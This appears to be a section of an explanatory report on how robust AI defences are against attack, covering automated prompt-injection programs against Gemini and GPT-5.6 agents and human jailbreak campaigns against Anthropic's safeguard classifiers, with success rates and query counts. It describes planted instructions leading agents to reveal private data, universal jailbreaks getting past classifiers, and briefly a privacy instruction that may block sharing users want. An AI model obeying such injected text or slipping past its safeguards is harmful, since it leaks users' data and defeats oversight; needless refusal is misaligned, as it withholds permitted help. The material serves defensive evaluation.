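Shi and colleagues then used three attack programs to search for new attacks on Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic rewrite the planted instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random strings. The adversarial training had included the tool used in the email task but not the one used in the calendar task. The table gives success rates for the best attack each program found.

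| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but this overstates the protection because a sensible attacker would use TAP. On the calendar task, retraining barely affected TAP's success rate. Retraining didn't make TAP need more queries either. The best attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries to build on each task, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without these tests, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

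On the calendar task, a written instruction not to reveal private information reduced attack success more than retraining did. When DeepMind added the instruction, the TAP attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, such an instruction may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

GPT-5.6 did much better against an attacker that could query it. Using scenarios from a public contest, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the figure at about 3.8% and points out that the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 54% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but they probably aren't, since some scenarios are harder to attack than others. OpenAI ran the test without the other safeguards used with the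 deployed model.

The bigger problem is that GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. GPT-Red could adjust an attack after seeing GPT-5.6's response, but it had never been trained against GPT-5.6. Similarly, PDF detectors retrained on EvadeML did very well against it but failed against other attack programs. A stronger test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 or recruit people to attack it.

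NIST describes a public contest in which participants developed new attacks on AI agents. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in a dataset from a 2025 contest, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. But the participants had written these attacks for older models, so the result is little evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist attacks they developed against it.

In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, both the attacker and the defender kept learning. The attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Defenders trained this way were more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could query the defender and refine its attacks. This agrees with the 20-round study, where data collected against an updated classifier was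 better than data collected against a fixed one.

OpenAI aims to keep making its browser agent harder to attack, but doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It released the retrained model to all Atlas users without publishing a measure of how much harder attacks had become.

### Hours of work against safeguard classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports attackers' effort in hours. An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In Anthropic's bug bounty programme, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on many different questions.

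Cunningham and colleagues asked people to find strategies that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a strategy exploiting it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
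| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Classifier on the model's internal signals, then a larger one | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the newest system had the same flaw rate as the oldest, attackers would find about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three later systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of an improvement. Payments and questions also changed between tests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

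Against the oldest system, four strategies worked on all eight questions, and attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each. The only such strategy against the second system took 100 hours to find. Participants in the paid programme found none against the last two systems, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools.

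Retraining on new attacks explains only part of this progress, if any. The second system reused the old request classifier's training method and improved mainly because its input included both the request and the reply. Some replies look harmless without the user's request, and a classifier given only the reply lacks that context however many times it is retrained.
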